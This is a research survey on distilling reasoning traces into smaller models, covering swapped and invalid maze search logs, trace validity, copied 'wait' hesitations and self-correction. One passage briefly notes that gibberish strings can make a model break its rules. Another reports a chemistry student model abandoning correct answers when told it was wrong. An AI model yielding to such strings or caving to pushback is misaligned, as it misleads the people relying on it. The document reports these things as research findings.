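Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, held the problems fixed and varied the source of the solutions. Their main student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempted 100,000 problems eight times each, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They then had GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, either polish these solutions or write new ones. A reward model, a program trained to grade solutions, scored every set.

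They trained with two losses. One was the ordinary cloning loss. The other multiplies the loss on each token by the probability $p$ that the student already gives it:

$$-\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,\log p$$

The notation $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats this factor as a fixed weight.

| Solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy, ordinary loss (%) | Accuracy, weighted loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
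| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| From the original dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Student's own, polished by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |

With the weighted loss, the ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by reward score. The student learned most from its own solutions, which had the lowest reward scores. Three other students, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, also learned more from their own solutions than from GPT-5.2's.

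However, the weighted loss favors familiar text by design. A token the student gives a 90% probability carries 45 times the weight of one at 2%, so the student learns little of what is new to it in GPT-5.2's solutions. With the ordinary loss, which most distillation uses, GPT-5.2's solutions were marginally better for the main student and clearly better for DeepSeek-Math-7B (10.5% against 7.5%), while the other two students still did better with their own solutions. The paradox therefore occurs in some settings, but it is less general than it appears from the weighted results.

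To produce the polished solutions, GPT-5.2 started from the student's own text and was told to change as little as possible. It still changed the notation, such as by dropping the spaces around symbols, and merged numbered steps into dense paragraphs. Qian and colleagues then asked for repairs that kept the student's style. With the weighted loss, GPT-5.2's repairs brought the student to 38.2%, and repairs by Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model from the student's own family, brought it to 39.1%. Fixing errors therefore helped, as long as the repairs kept the student's style.

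Perplexity alone doesn't account for these scores. GPT-5.2's two versions had similar perplexities (1.85 and 1.78) but differed by four points in accuracy, while Qwen's version, at 1.46, was far more familiar but only one point better. The versions also differ in more than style. In one problem about two people's ages, the student set up a wrong equation, tried the ages 13, 14, 15 and 16 in turn, and reached the correct answer by luck. GPT-5.2's polished version corrects the equation and replaces the search with a line of modular arithmetic. This solution is better, but it may be harder for a small student to reproduce than a list of attempts.

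Shuffling a trace breaks its logic but also makes the text less predictable. Li and colleagues didn't measure by how much, so unfamiliar text could account for part of what they found. The lemonade traces help separate the two effects because they damage the inferences but leave the text almost as familiar, and the scores still fell.

Elicitation and familiarity are hard to separate in these experiments, since the students that gained the most were usually strong Qwen models learning from other Qwen models. The weak students of Yang and colleagues lacked the skills and also learned from unfamiliar text, ten examples from a Qwen model. Qian and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects, because they trained weak students on solutions the students had written themselves, the most familiar text possible. Llama-3.2-3B still averaged only about 5% with either loss. Familiar traces are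 not enough for a student like that, and a large improvement would require inferences it can't yet make.

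## Correct answers from invalid traces in maze solving

Chandra and colleagues had to read traces by hand to find out how often a correct answer followed from faulty reasoning, and they read only ten of each kind. A program can't do this reliably for mathematical prose, which has no fixed rules for what counts as a legal step. The log of a known algorithm does have such rules, so a program can check thousands of traces line by line for trace validity, meaning that every step is legal under the procedure the trace is supposed to follow.

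In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured trace validity in models that solve mazes. They used the architecture of a small Qwen language model, with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained the models from random weights, so the models had seen only mazes, search logs and routes. The models were trained to imitate a search algorithm called A* ("A star").

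### A search log that a program can check

Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid of free cells and wall cells. The model reads the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, then writes a search log and a plan, in that order. The plan is a route from start to goal.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It ranks each open cell $n$ by

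$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell and $h(n)$ is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1,3) and the goal at (2,5). The neighboring cell (1,4) is one step from the start and at least two from the goal, so its total is 3. The cell (0,3) is also one step from the start but at least four from the goal, so its total is 5, and A* explores (1,4) first. It closes that cell, adds its free neighbors to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. The log records each of these operations as the word "create" or "close", followed by the cell's coordinates and two costs.

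The checker replays each trace and rejects it if any line is malformed or if the search ever enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't a neighbor, or closes a cell that wasn't open. It also rejects the trace if the search never reaches the goal or if the plan differs from the route the search found. It doesn't require the search to close the open cell with the lowest total, so a trace can pass without following A*'s order of exploration.

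The main student learned from 500,000 mazes built with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, 79.9% of its plans were correct, and 97.7% of those had valid traces.

The link between valid traces and correct plans was weaker on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a separate model on 50,000 mazes for which A*'s log had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 67.8% of the model's plans were correct, and 87.9% of those had valid traces. On 500 mazes with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found 81 correct plans, and 42 of them (51.8%) had valid traces. They conclude that the model had learned to imitate the style of the algorithm without learning how it works.

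That may be too harsh, because a longer log has more chances for error. Each operation takes about five tokens, so these logs contain at least 800 operations. A model that got each operation right 99.92% of the time would write 800 of them without an error only 53% of the time. A* also explores many dead ends, and an illegal step in a dead end need not affect the route. A correct plan after an invalid trace could therefore come from a model that ignored its search or from one that searched almost perfectly.

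### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then gave each training maze the search log of a different maze, but kept its own correct plan. These are the percentages of correct plans:

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
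| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The first three kinds of maze have no loops, and the depth-first ones have long corridors. The last two can have loops and open areas, like caves.

The students trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one. They typically began by exploring a cell that wasn't the start, as if searching a different maze. They still solved about as many Wilson mazes as the student trained on correct traces, and far more than the one trained on plans alone. Their largest advantage over correct traces was on drunkard's-walk mazes. Among students trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the one given swapped traces scored 95.4% there, and the one given correct traces scored 62.1%. When Valmeekam and colleagues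 retrained both from different starting values, the scores were 87.8% and 66.3%, so the gap wasn't due to chance in a single run.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. The student solved 64.7% of new Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. When all were swapped, accuracy rose back to at least the level reached with correct traces. They infer from this U-shaped curve that traces need to be consistent rather than correct.

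Another possible explanation for the dip in the middle of the curve is that mixed training makes the task harder. A student trained only on correct traces can base its plan on them, and one trained only on unrelated traces can learn to ignore them. A student trained on both has to distinguish which kind it has just written in order to use or ignore it. Under this explanation, the student's plans would depend on its traces at the end of the curve where all the training traces were correct.

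### What the swapped traces supplied

Swapped traces can't have taught the student to search the maze in front of it. Write $q$ for the maze, $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the plan. Because the trace belongs to an unrelated maze, it carries no information about the plan:

$$p(a\mid q,r)=p(a\mid q)$$

The student trained on swapped traces has to work out the route internally, using only the description of the maze. The student trained only on plans had to do the same and solved 10% of the Wilson mazes, so the swapped traces must have helped in some other way.

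The traces may help by giving the network more computation. It does a limited amount of work per token, and a trace gives it a thousand or more tokens in which to process the maze before it writes the first move. The traces may also help by providing extra training. Even a trace from the wrong maze shows which cells are neighbors and what corridors look like, and it adds many tokens to the loss. Consistency alone can't explain the benefit, because the data with only plans was also consistent.

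Two other students, which Valmeekam and colleagues did not train, could have helped to separate these possibilities. One would write meaningless filler tokens in place of the trace, so it would get the extra computation but not learn about mazes from a trace. The other would write the trace after the plan, as in the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues. It would still learn from the trace, but without extra computation before the plan.

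The student trained on swapped traces isn't causally confused under the three-part test (a feature accompanies the teacher's choice without causing it, the student relies on it, and this does harm). The content of a swapped trace is unrelated to the plan, so the student gains nothing by relying on it. The student trained on correct traces comes closer to meeting the test, but its failure looks more like ordinary distribution shift, because the search in A* determines the route and the trace is therefore a cause of the plan. This student did worse on some unfamiliar mazes, and it may have relied on its trace and failed when the trace went wrong. Across all five kinds of maze, 31% of the traces from the Searchformer-style student with correct traces were malformed, against 4% for its swapped counterpart, which could write a familiar-looking trace for any maze.

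### Reinforcement learning and trace length

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made the students more accurate but did not reliably make their traces valid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained them on 10,000 further mazes and rewarded only correct plans, so there was no pressure to keep the traces valid. The Wilson student trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on the kind of maze it was trained on, but still produced no valid traces. Its counterpart trained on correct traces reached 89.6%, and about 98% of its correct plans had valid traces. For the Searchformer-style student trained on correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Trace validity doesn't show whether a model uses the trace to reach its answer, though, and some researchers argue that such training makes answers depend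 more on the written reasoning.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether students write longer traces for harder mazes, measuring difficulty by the length of A*'s own log. Over all five kinds of maze, the correlation for the Wilson student was 0.008. Its rank correlation was 0.98 on Wilson mazes alone, where ordering the mazes by the length of its traces or of A*'s gave almost the same result, but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) gave a Wilson-trained model 100 grids with no walls. It solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. They conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard it is.

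The evidence for this comes mostly from problems the model couldn't solve. The Wilson student solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, so the correlation of 0.02 describes only failed searches. A long trace can evidently mean that a model can't find a solution, but these results provide little evidence about trace length on unfamiliar problems that a model can solve.

### Larger models and longer calculations

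A small model trained from scratch on one task is a poor stand-in for a distilled language model, which starts with language and a good deal of mathematics. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search logs written out in English. These are its percentages of correct plans:

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
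|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans alone | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained model. But on three kinds of maze it did slightly worse than the model trained only on plans, and on a fourth it did much worse, so swapped traces no longer gave their main benefit. Correct traces raised the score on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct plan for those mazes had a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, in which case it mainly had to learn the answer format.

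A later study by some of the same researchers, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that content matters. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems. The program that generates the problems also records which quantities each step needs, so it can check every line of a solution. On problems like those in training, which were mostly short, models trained with swapped traces scored 81.7% and models trained with no traces scored 87.6%. On problems with 15 operations, the most in the training data, models scored 19.9% with swapped traces, 24.7% with no traces and 98.8% with correct traces. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

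Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, while longer arithmetic problems require more steps in sequence. A network can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token, so it has to write down intermediate results for problems beyond some length. The results in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) fit this explanation. Small models' answers depended strongly on the written steps in a task with two successive lookups, which a model trained without steps couldn't do. Their answers didn't clearly depend on the steps in comparison and sorting tasks, which models could do without them.

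Even so, a trace can be useful without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in roughly the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace. The scrambled sentences still contained the names and numbers, and the later steps were intact. The student trained on these traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, compared with 83.3% for a student trained on intact traces and 18.0% for one trained without traces.

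Validity is also a strict standard. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers from the student trained on intact traces came with an invalid trace. In nearly half of these 750 cases, the error couldn't affect the answer, either because the student used a wrong quantity that didn't change the value or because a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

### Wrong traces in question answering

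Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment on pretrained models that answer questions about a text. Each trace has two parts, which name the type of question and the fact that answers it. For the incorrect traces, they substituted a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer. CoTemp contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reasoning exercises. These are the percentages of correct answers:

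| Questions | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

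Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, and training without traces was best in three. These results support Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct traces don't reliably improve answers, but not the stronger claim that correctness is irrelevant. Training on correct traces also didn't ensure that the model wrote correct ones. On CoTemp, the Qwen student trained this way identified the question type correctly only 47% of the time, so its answers often came after a mistake in its trace.

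The two small students trained on traces with wrong facts still scored 57% and 74% for naming the right fact on CoTemp. Either the measure gives credit for partial matches, or the training traces were less wrong than intended.

Bhambri and colleagues also had 100 people rate how well different kinds of trace helped them understand the answer. Participants rated DeepSeek-R1's long traces about 3.3 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the short rule-based traces, even though training on the R1 traces generally produced the most accurate student models.

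### Whether the tokens carry meaning

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on these studies to argue that researchers should stop describing such tokens as reasoning or thinking. They say that a model that writes "aha" has had no sudden insight, because the only change before its next token is that "aha" is now in the prefix. They suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it makes a correct answer more likely. Such an addition can work without making sense to a person, just as some strings of gibberish can get a model to break its rules. They recommend checking the answer itself to decide whether to trust it.

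Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that traces can have a meaning people can read, but argue that it may be a coincidence inherited from human text, so nobody should rely on it. They also exempt research into how traces help the model. As support, they cite the experiments in which Li and colleagues trained students on traces with wrong digits. But shuffling the steps in the same experiments removed most of the benefit, which is hard to explain if the logical order of a trace doesn't matter.

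Other results suggest that the content of reasoning traces matters. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trains student models to operate websites using a teacher's sessions. The students completed 41.5% of tasks when trained with the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% when trained without it. Shortened reasoning was worse than none, even though its format was consistent. Students completed 31.0% of tasks when each block of reasoning was cut to 500 characters and 26.8% when it was cut to 250.

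Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether extra tokens help simply by allowing more computation. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter and longer traces that followed the same plan. In most of the reasoning models, the longer trace was no more likely to end in a correct answer. Where longer traces did help, the extra text tended to contain checks. In a second experiment, they wrote short and wordy versions of traces, with all the numbers hidden. The wordy versions helped, but filler of the same length didn't. These results don't rule out that extra computation helped in the maze experiments, because the student models there were trained on hundreds of thousands of unrelated traces and could have learned to compute while writing them.

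Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, take a position between the two sides. They agree that a trace isn't a faithful explanation, but they argue that its tokens carry the state of the computation, since a model passes nothing else from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write down useful results, but perhaps in a private code, with every number ten too high, for example. An observer could then misread the board even though the person depended on it.

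This view fits the scrambled arithmetic traces well, because their numbers remained useful even though the sentences made no sense. It fits the swapped maze traces less easily, because training did not encourage the student to store anything about the current maze. If the view is right, changing a token should also change the computation that follows. Valmeekam and colleagues edited only the training traces, so their results do not show how much the student trained on correct traces depended on its search.

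## Copied length, hesitation and self-correction

A program can check a maze log line by line, but not the long, hesitant prose of a reasoning model. Researchers have instead measured how often students show these habits and when. How often a student writes "Wait" shows whether it has copied the word. To find out whether the word serves the same function as in the teacher's traces, researchers need to check whether the student writes it more often after an error. Similarly, they need to check whether the student's traces get longer on harder problems. A student that writes "Wait" at random can match its teacher's overall rate without writing it more often after errors.

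### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often 120 models and training checkpoints wrote "wait" when answering MATH500 problems. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, while the model it started from wrote it less than 0.01 times. Fourteen models started from a base model that didn't use "wait" and were fine-tuned on traces. Thirteen of them picked up the word, and the other wrote "but" and "perhaps" very often instead.

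Reinforcement learning alone almost never produced the word "wait". Only one of 18 models trained this way from such a base began to use it, although the median gain in accuracy was 42.9 points. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. How often a model writes the word is therefore strong evidence of what it learned from, but very weak evidence of how well it reasons.

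A student model will copy the word "Wait" even when it contributes little to the reasoning. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and it then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning for correct answers, it never wrote the word in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Reinforcement learning had also shortened its responses, but the word nearly disappeared even when the researchers allowed longer ones. In OLMo-3, an open model already trained on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate, from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. A different training recipe from the same starting point did not, so it's hard to say in general whether reinforcement learning preserves the word.

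### Trace length and human reaction times

Some researchers have found that reasoning models write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether this still holds after distillation. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about someone who copies the way people in Handan walk and forgets his own.

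The researchers compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, six instruction-tuned models from the same families as the students, and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a dedicated reasoning model. The problems covered arithmetic in digits and in words, syllogisms, logical consistency, relations such as who is taller than whom, and everyday judgments about causes. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of its trace length with the logarithm of human reaction time.

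| | Correlation with human times | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 0.640 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.558 | 95.9 |
| Instruction-tuned models, average | 0.534 | 85.7 |
| Students, average | 0.341 | 90.0 |

The students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, mainly on syllogisms and relations, but their trace lengths followed human times less closely. They also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer. Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that a student lengthens its original output by a fixed factor, regardless of the problem's difficulty.

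That conclusion conflicts with their own correlations. If $C$ is the original length, then

$$\log(2.44\,C)=\log 2.44+\log C$$

so a fixed factor adds the same constant to every problem's log length and leaves the correlation exactly where it was. The correlation fell from 0.534 to 0.341, so the students must have lengthened some answers much more than others. The factor of 2.44 comes from a line fitted to averages, and it can't show what happened on individual problems.

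The claim that students fell below their own earlier level also needs qualification. DeepSeek trained most of these students from base models, so the instruction-tuned versions are closely related models, not the students before distillation.

Human reaction time is a doubtful standard here, partly because it includes reading time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.669 between item length and the time people took, and removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. Hu, Peng and colleagues describe no such step, and without it a model that merely restated long questions would show some correlation with human times. Human times are also noisy. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, their overall correlation with trace length was only 0.15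 to 0.19, but in averages by kind of decision it came close to the highest value possible given the noise. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 on abstract grid puzzles, where people and models also differed in whether their longer attempts succeeded.

These objections don't explain why the students did worse than the instruction-tuned models, since the human times were the same for all of them. But DeepSeek trained the students to imitate R1, not people, so it is fairer to compare their lengths with R1's, which Hu, Peng and colleagues also did. The students' overall distribution of lengths was close to R1's, but problem by problem, after adjusting for differences between tasks, the correlation was only 0.32. For the instruction-tuned models, which were not trained on R1's traces, it was 0.39. That difference could be chance, but there is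 no sign that the students had learned which problems R1 uses more tokens on.

The tasks may have been too easy to show a link between length and difficulty. The students got about 98% of the arithmetic right, so there was little need for longer traces on some sums than on others. On MATH500, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's responses into ten groups by length. R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among moderately short responses and was 44.4% in the longest group. Its 7-billion-parameter student showed a similar drop, from 91.1% to 24.4%. Length has therefore kept some of its link to difficulty in the student, at least on problems hard enough to make it fail.

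### A chemistry student that rarely reconsiders

Students copy a lack of hesitation just as readily. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the product recorded in a set of US patent reactions. For each of 40,000 training reactions, the teacher, Kimi K3, was given the recorded product in its prompt and wrote a trace. After distillation, the researchers trained the main student, Qwen3-8B, on its own correct traces, and then on pairs of its own traces in which only one reached the right product.

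They counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively" at each stage:

| | Phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one (%) | Accuracy on 5,000 new reactions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 11.9 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Teacher's training traces | 0.23 | 10.6 | – |
| After distillation | 0.27 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| After training on its own correct traces | 0.32 | 13.6 | 38.9 |
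| After training on pairs | 0.33 | 14.6 | 42.8 |

The untrained model's responses averaged 3,934 tokens, so each contained about 47 such phrases, yet the model almost never found the product. The distilled student wrote about one phrase in every eight responses. It had clearly copied the rate in its training data, but little was lost, because the untrained model's hesitation had been useless.

Aneesh and colleagues give two possible reasons why the teacher's traces contain so little backtracking. The teacher could see the product, and the prompt asked for a concise trace of 150 to 300 words under fixed headings. They did not separate the effects of the two, and either could be enough. Kim and colleagues saw reflection words become much rarer when a model had a full solution in its prompt. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) adds that a teacher favored self-correction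 words after a student's mistake when it was told what was wrong, but not when it was shown only the correct solution. The chemistry student also learned only from the text that Kimi K3 returned, not from its internal reasoning, which may have contained more backtracking.

Aneesh and colleagues added instructions to the prompt to test whether the student could reconsider usefully when asked. Asking it to consider alternatives raised the rate of backtracking phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens but left accuracy essentially unchanged. Asking it to think more lengthened its reasoning from 488 to 651 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. That loss came from answers the scoring program couldn't read, and accuracy was slightly higher among readable answers. No instruction helped at the later stages either. The traces also show little real reconsideration. Only 7% to 11% move from one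 chemical structure to a different one, and most of those moves are between two structures, neither of which is the recorded product. Such moves can include ordinary intermediate steps.

The student was also easy to talk out of a correct answer. The researchers returned its answer with a comment, whether or not the answer was right, and measured how often the next answer differed in correctness. Here are the results right after distillation and at the end of training:

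| | Correct answers lost (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to review, after distillation | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Told it was wrong, after distillation | 31.0 | 6.3 |
| New attempt without comment, after distillation | 41.8 | 17.2 |
| Asked to review, final student | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Told it was wrong, final student | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| New attempt without comment, final student | 25.1 | 17.4 |

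After a comment saying it was wrong, the student fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers, compared with about 17% when it started over. The final student also lost more correct answers after the comment than when it started over. It wrote far more backtracking phrases in response to the comment, but they didn't help it find the mistake. The comment's net harm, compared with a neutral request to review, grew from 3.7 points after distillation to 9.2 at the end.

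Not all of this can be attributed to imitation. Most of the increase came in the last stage, when the student learned from its own traces. The chat format also removed the student's earlier reasoning before the second turn, so it had to review its answer without the steps that led to it. And there was no comparison student trained on traces with real corrections, which is the experiment Aneesh and colleagues say is needed. They hypothesize that the student cannot tell when and how to revise.

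Their later stages mostly made the student more consistent. After distillation, single-attempt accuracy rose by about 13 points, but the share of reactions it could solve in at least one of nine attempts rose by only 4.1 points, to 67.9%. The same traces helped a stronger student much more. Distillation alone raised Qwen3.8-27B from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above the 57.4% that Kimi K3 scores when it isn't given the product. Some of that lead comes from the dataset, whose prompts often leave out the ingredient that drives a reaction. Kimi K3 then tends to answer that nothing happens. Its accuracy was only 2.6% on reductions, where that ingredient is nearly always missing, while students trained on the dataset learned to fill it in. The researchers didn't run the feedback tests on the larger student, so a concise, single-pass style may be much less of a handicap for a model with more knowledge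 of chemistry.

### Students that outperform reinforcement learning

Other student models have copied a hesitant style and improved a great deal. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on one R1 response to each of 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% of responses that were wrong. They compared this student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

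The student's use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" closely resembled R1's, while the models trained by reinforcement learning hardly used them. To test whether the words mattered, the researchers prevented the student from writing 16 of them. The scores are percentages, and HMMT is another hard mathematics contest:

| | Student | Student, words banned | Best of the three RL models | Untrained base |
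|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 34.9 |
| MATH500 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 70.1 |

The ban lowered the student's score on AIME 2025 by 12 or 15 points, depending on which baseline is used. The paper lists the unrestricted student's score as 52.9% where it reports the ban and 50.0% elsewhere. The loss was largest on the contest problems and small on MATH500. Even with the ban, the student roughly matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning model on every test.

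The banned student also found other ways to reconsider. It sometimes switched to Chinese to write the equivalent of "but wait, we may have missed some cases" and then carried on with the problem. Learning only to insert certain English words would not explain this. The behavior is good evidence for the argument by Hu, Lu and colleagues that the student had learned something about when to change course.

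The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The banned words include "but", "however", "though" and "me", which writers need for ordinary sentences, and no control banned 16 equally common words unrelated to doubt. Some of the loss may simply come from forcing the model into odd phrasing. The researchers also had GPT-4o count changes of approach and moments of self-monitoring. On AIME 2024, the ban reduced changes of approach from 7.9 to 4.4 per response and moments of self-monitoring from 7.6 to 4.6. Such counts need checking against human readers. When Kou and colleagues had a language model label revisions at two stages of one model's training, its labels showed revisions falling by half, whereas human labels showed a rise.

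The drop is compatible with the small effect that Li and colleagues saw when they removed reflection words from the training traces, because this student lost words it had already learned to use. The comparison also does not show that imitation is generally better than reinforcement learning, since the student benefited from R1's own reinforcement learning by imitating R1.

### Whether self-corrections follow real errors

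A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether the model reacts. Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both. They recorded whether a phrase such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. If $H$ is the share of continuations with such a phrase after an error and $F$ the share without an error, the sensitivity is

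$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that hesitates at random scores zero.

Two OLMo-3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had sensitivities of 0.82 and 0.97 after fine-tuning on traces and some preference training, but before any reinforcement learning. The other figures that Kou and colleagues report imply that the smaller model hesitated after about 71% of errors and 39% of correct steps. Reinforcement learning then changed the sensitivities only slightly, to 1.02 and 0.86. These models therefore hesitate more often after errors than after correct steps, but a hesitation is far from a reliable sign of an error. If one step in five were wrong, only about 31% of the smaller model's hesitations would follow an error, compared with 20% if it hesitated at random.

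The 7-billion-parameter base model already used "wait" and had a sensitivity of 0.57, so this isn't a clean test of distillation. A planted arithmetic slip is also much easier to notice than a bad choice of method.

The number of examples a model imitates may affect how useful its hesitations are. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared two 32-billion-parameter students of R1. DeepSeek trained one on about 800,000 examples, and another group trained the other, s1.1, on about 1,000. The researchers stopped each model at many points in each trace and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. This probability often rose in one sudden jump. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as DeepSeek's student, but each "wait" from DeepSeek's student was about four times as likely to come shortly before a large rise. DeepSeek's student also gave "Wait"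 a higher probability at the start of a paragraph in traces that ended wrongly (26%) than in those that ended correctly (15%).

Suppressing "Wait", "Alternatively" and other words typical of failed traces lowered the average score of DeepSeek's student from 81.0% to 77.3%, but s1.1's score rose from 70.2% to 71.2%. Hwang and colleagues infer that s1.1 had learned to use the words often without learning when to use them. Their data fit that explanation, but a better solver would also be more likely to find the answer after any given word. They acknowledge that their analysis of the jumps is correlational. A small training set can't be the whole explanation, since the student of Hu, Lu and colleagues learned from 920 traces and its score fell much more when it couldn't use such words.

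Training on corrections has so far done little to help students fix their errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that fine-tuning on traces with more reflection made a student's first answer more accurate. However, using more traces that corrected a wrong answer, rather than rechecked a right one, didn't make the student more likely to fix its own wrong answers. In a small pilot by Qiu and Agarwal, students got better at predicting the text of verified corrections but not reliably better at recovering from errors. The model already solved 86% to 92% of the pilot's test questions before this training, so there was little room to improve.

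Corrections can also become less trustworthy as scores rise. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a student model that answered more medical questions correctly after being distilled on them. The share of steps that a language model judged to contain factual errors rose by 16 to 20 percentage points where the student corrected itself or backtracked, and by 31 points where it proposed a diagnosis.

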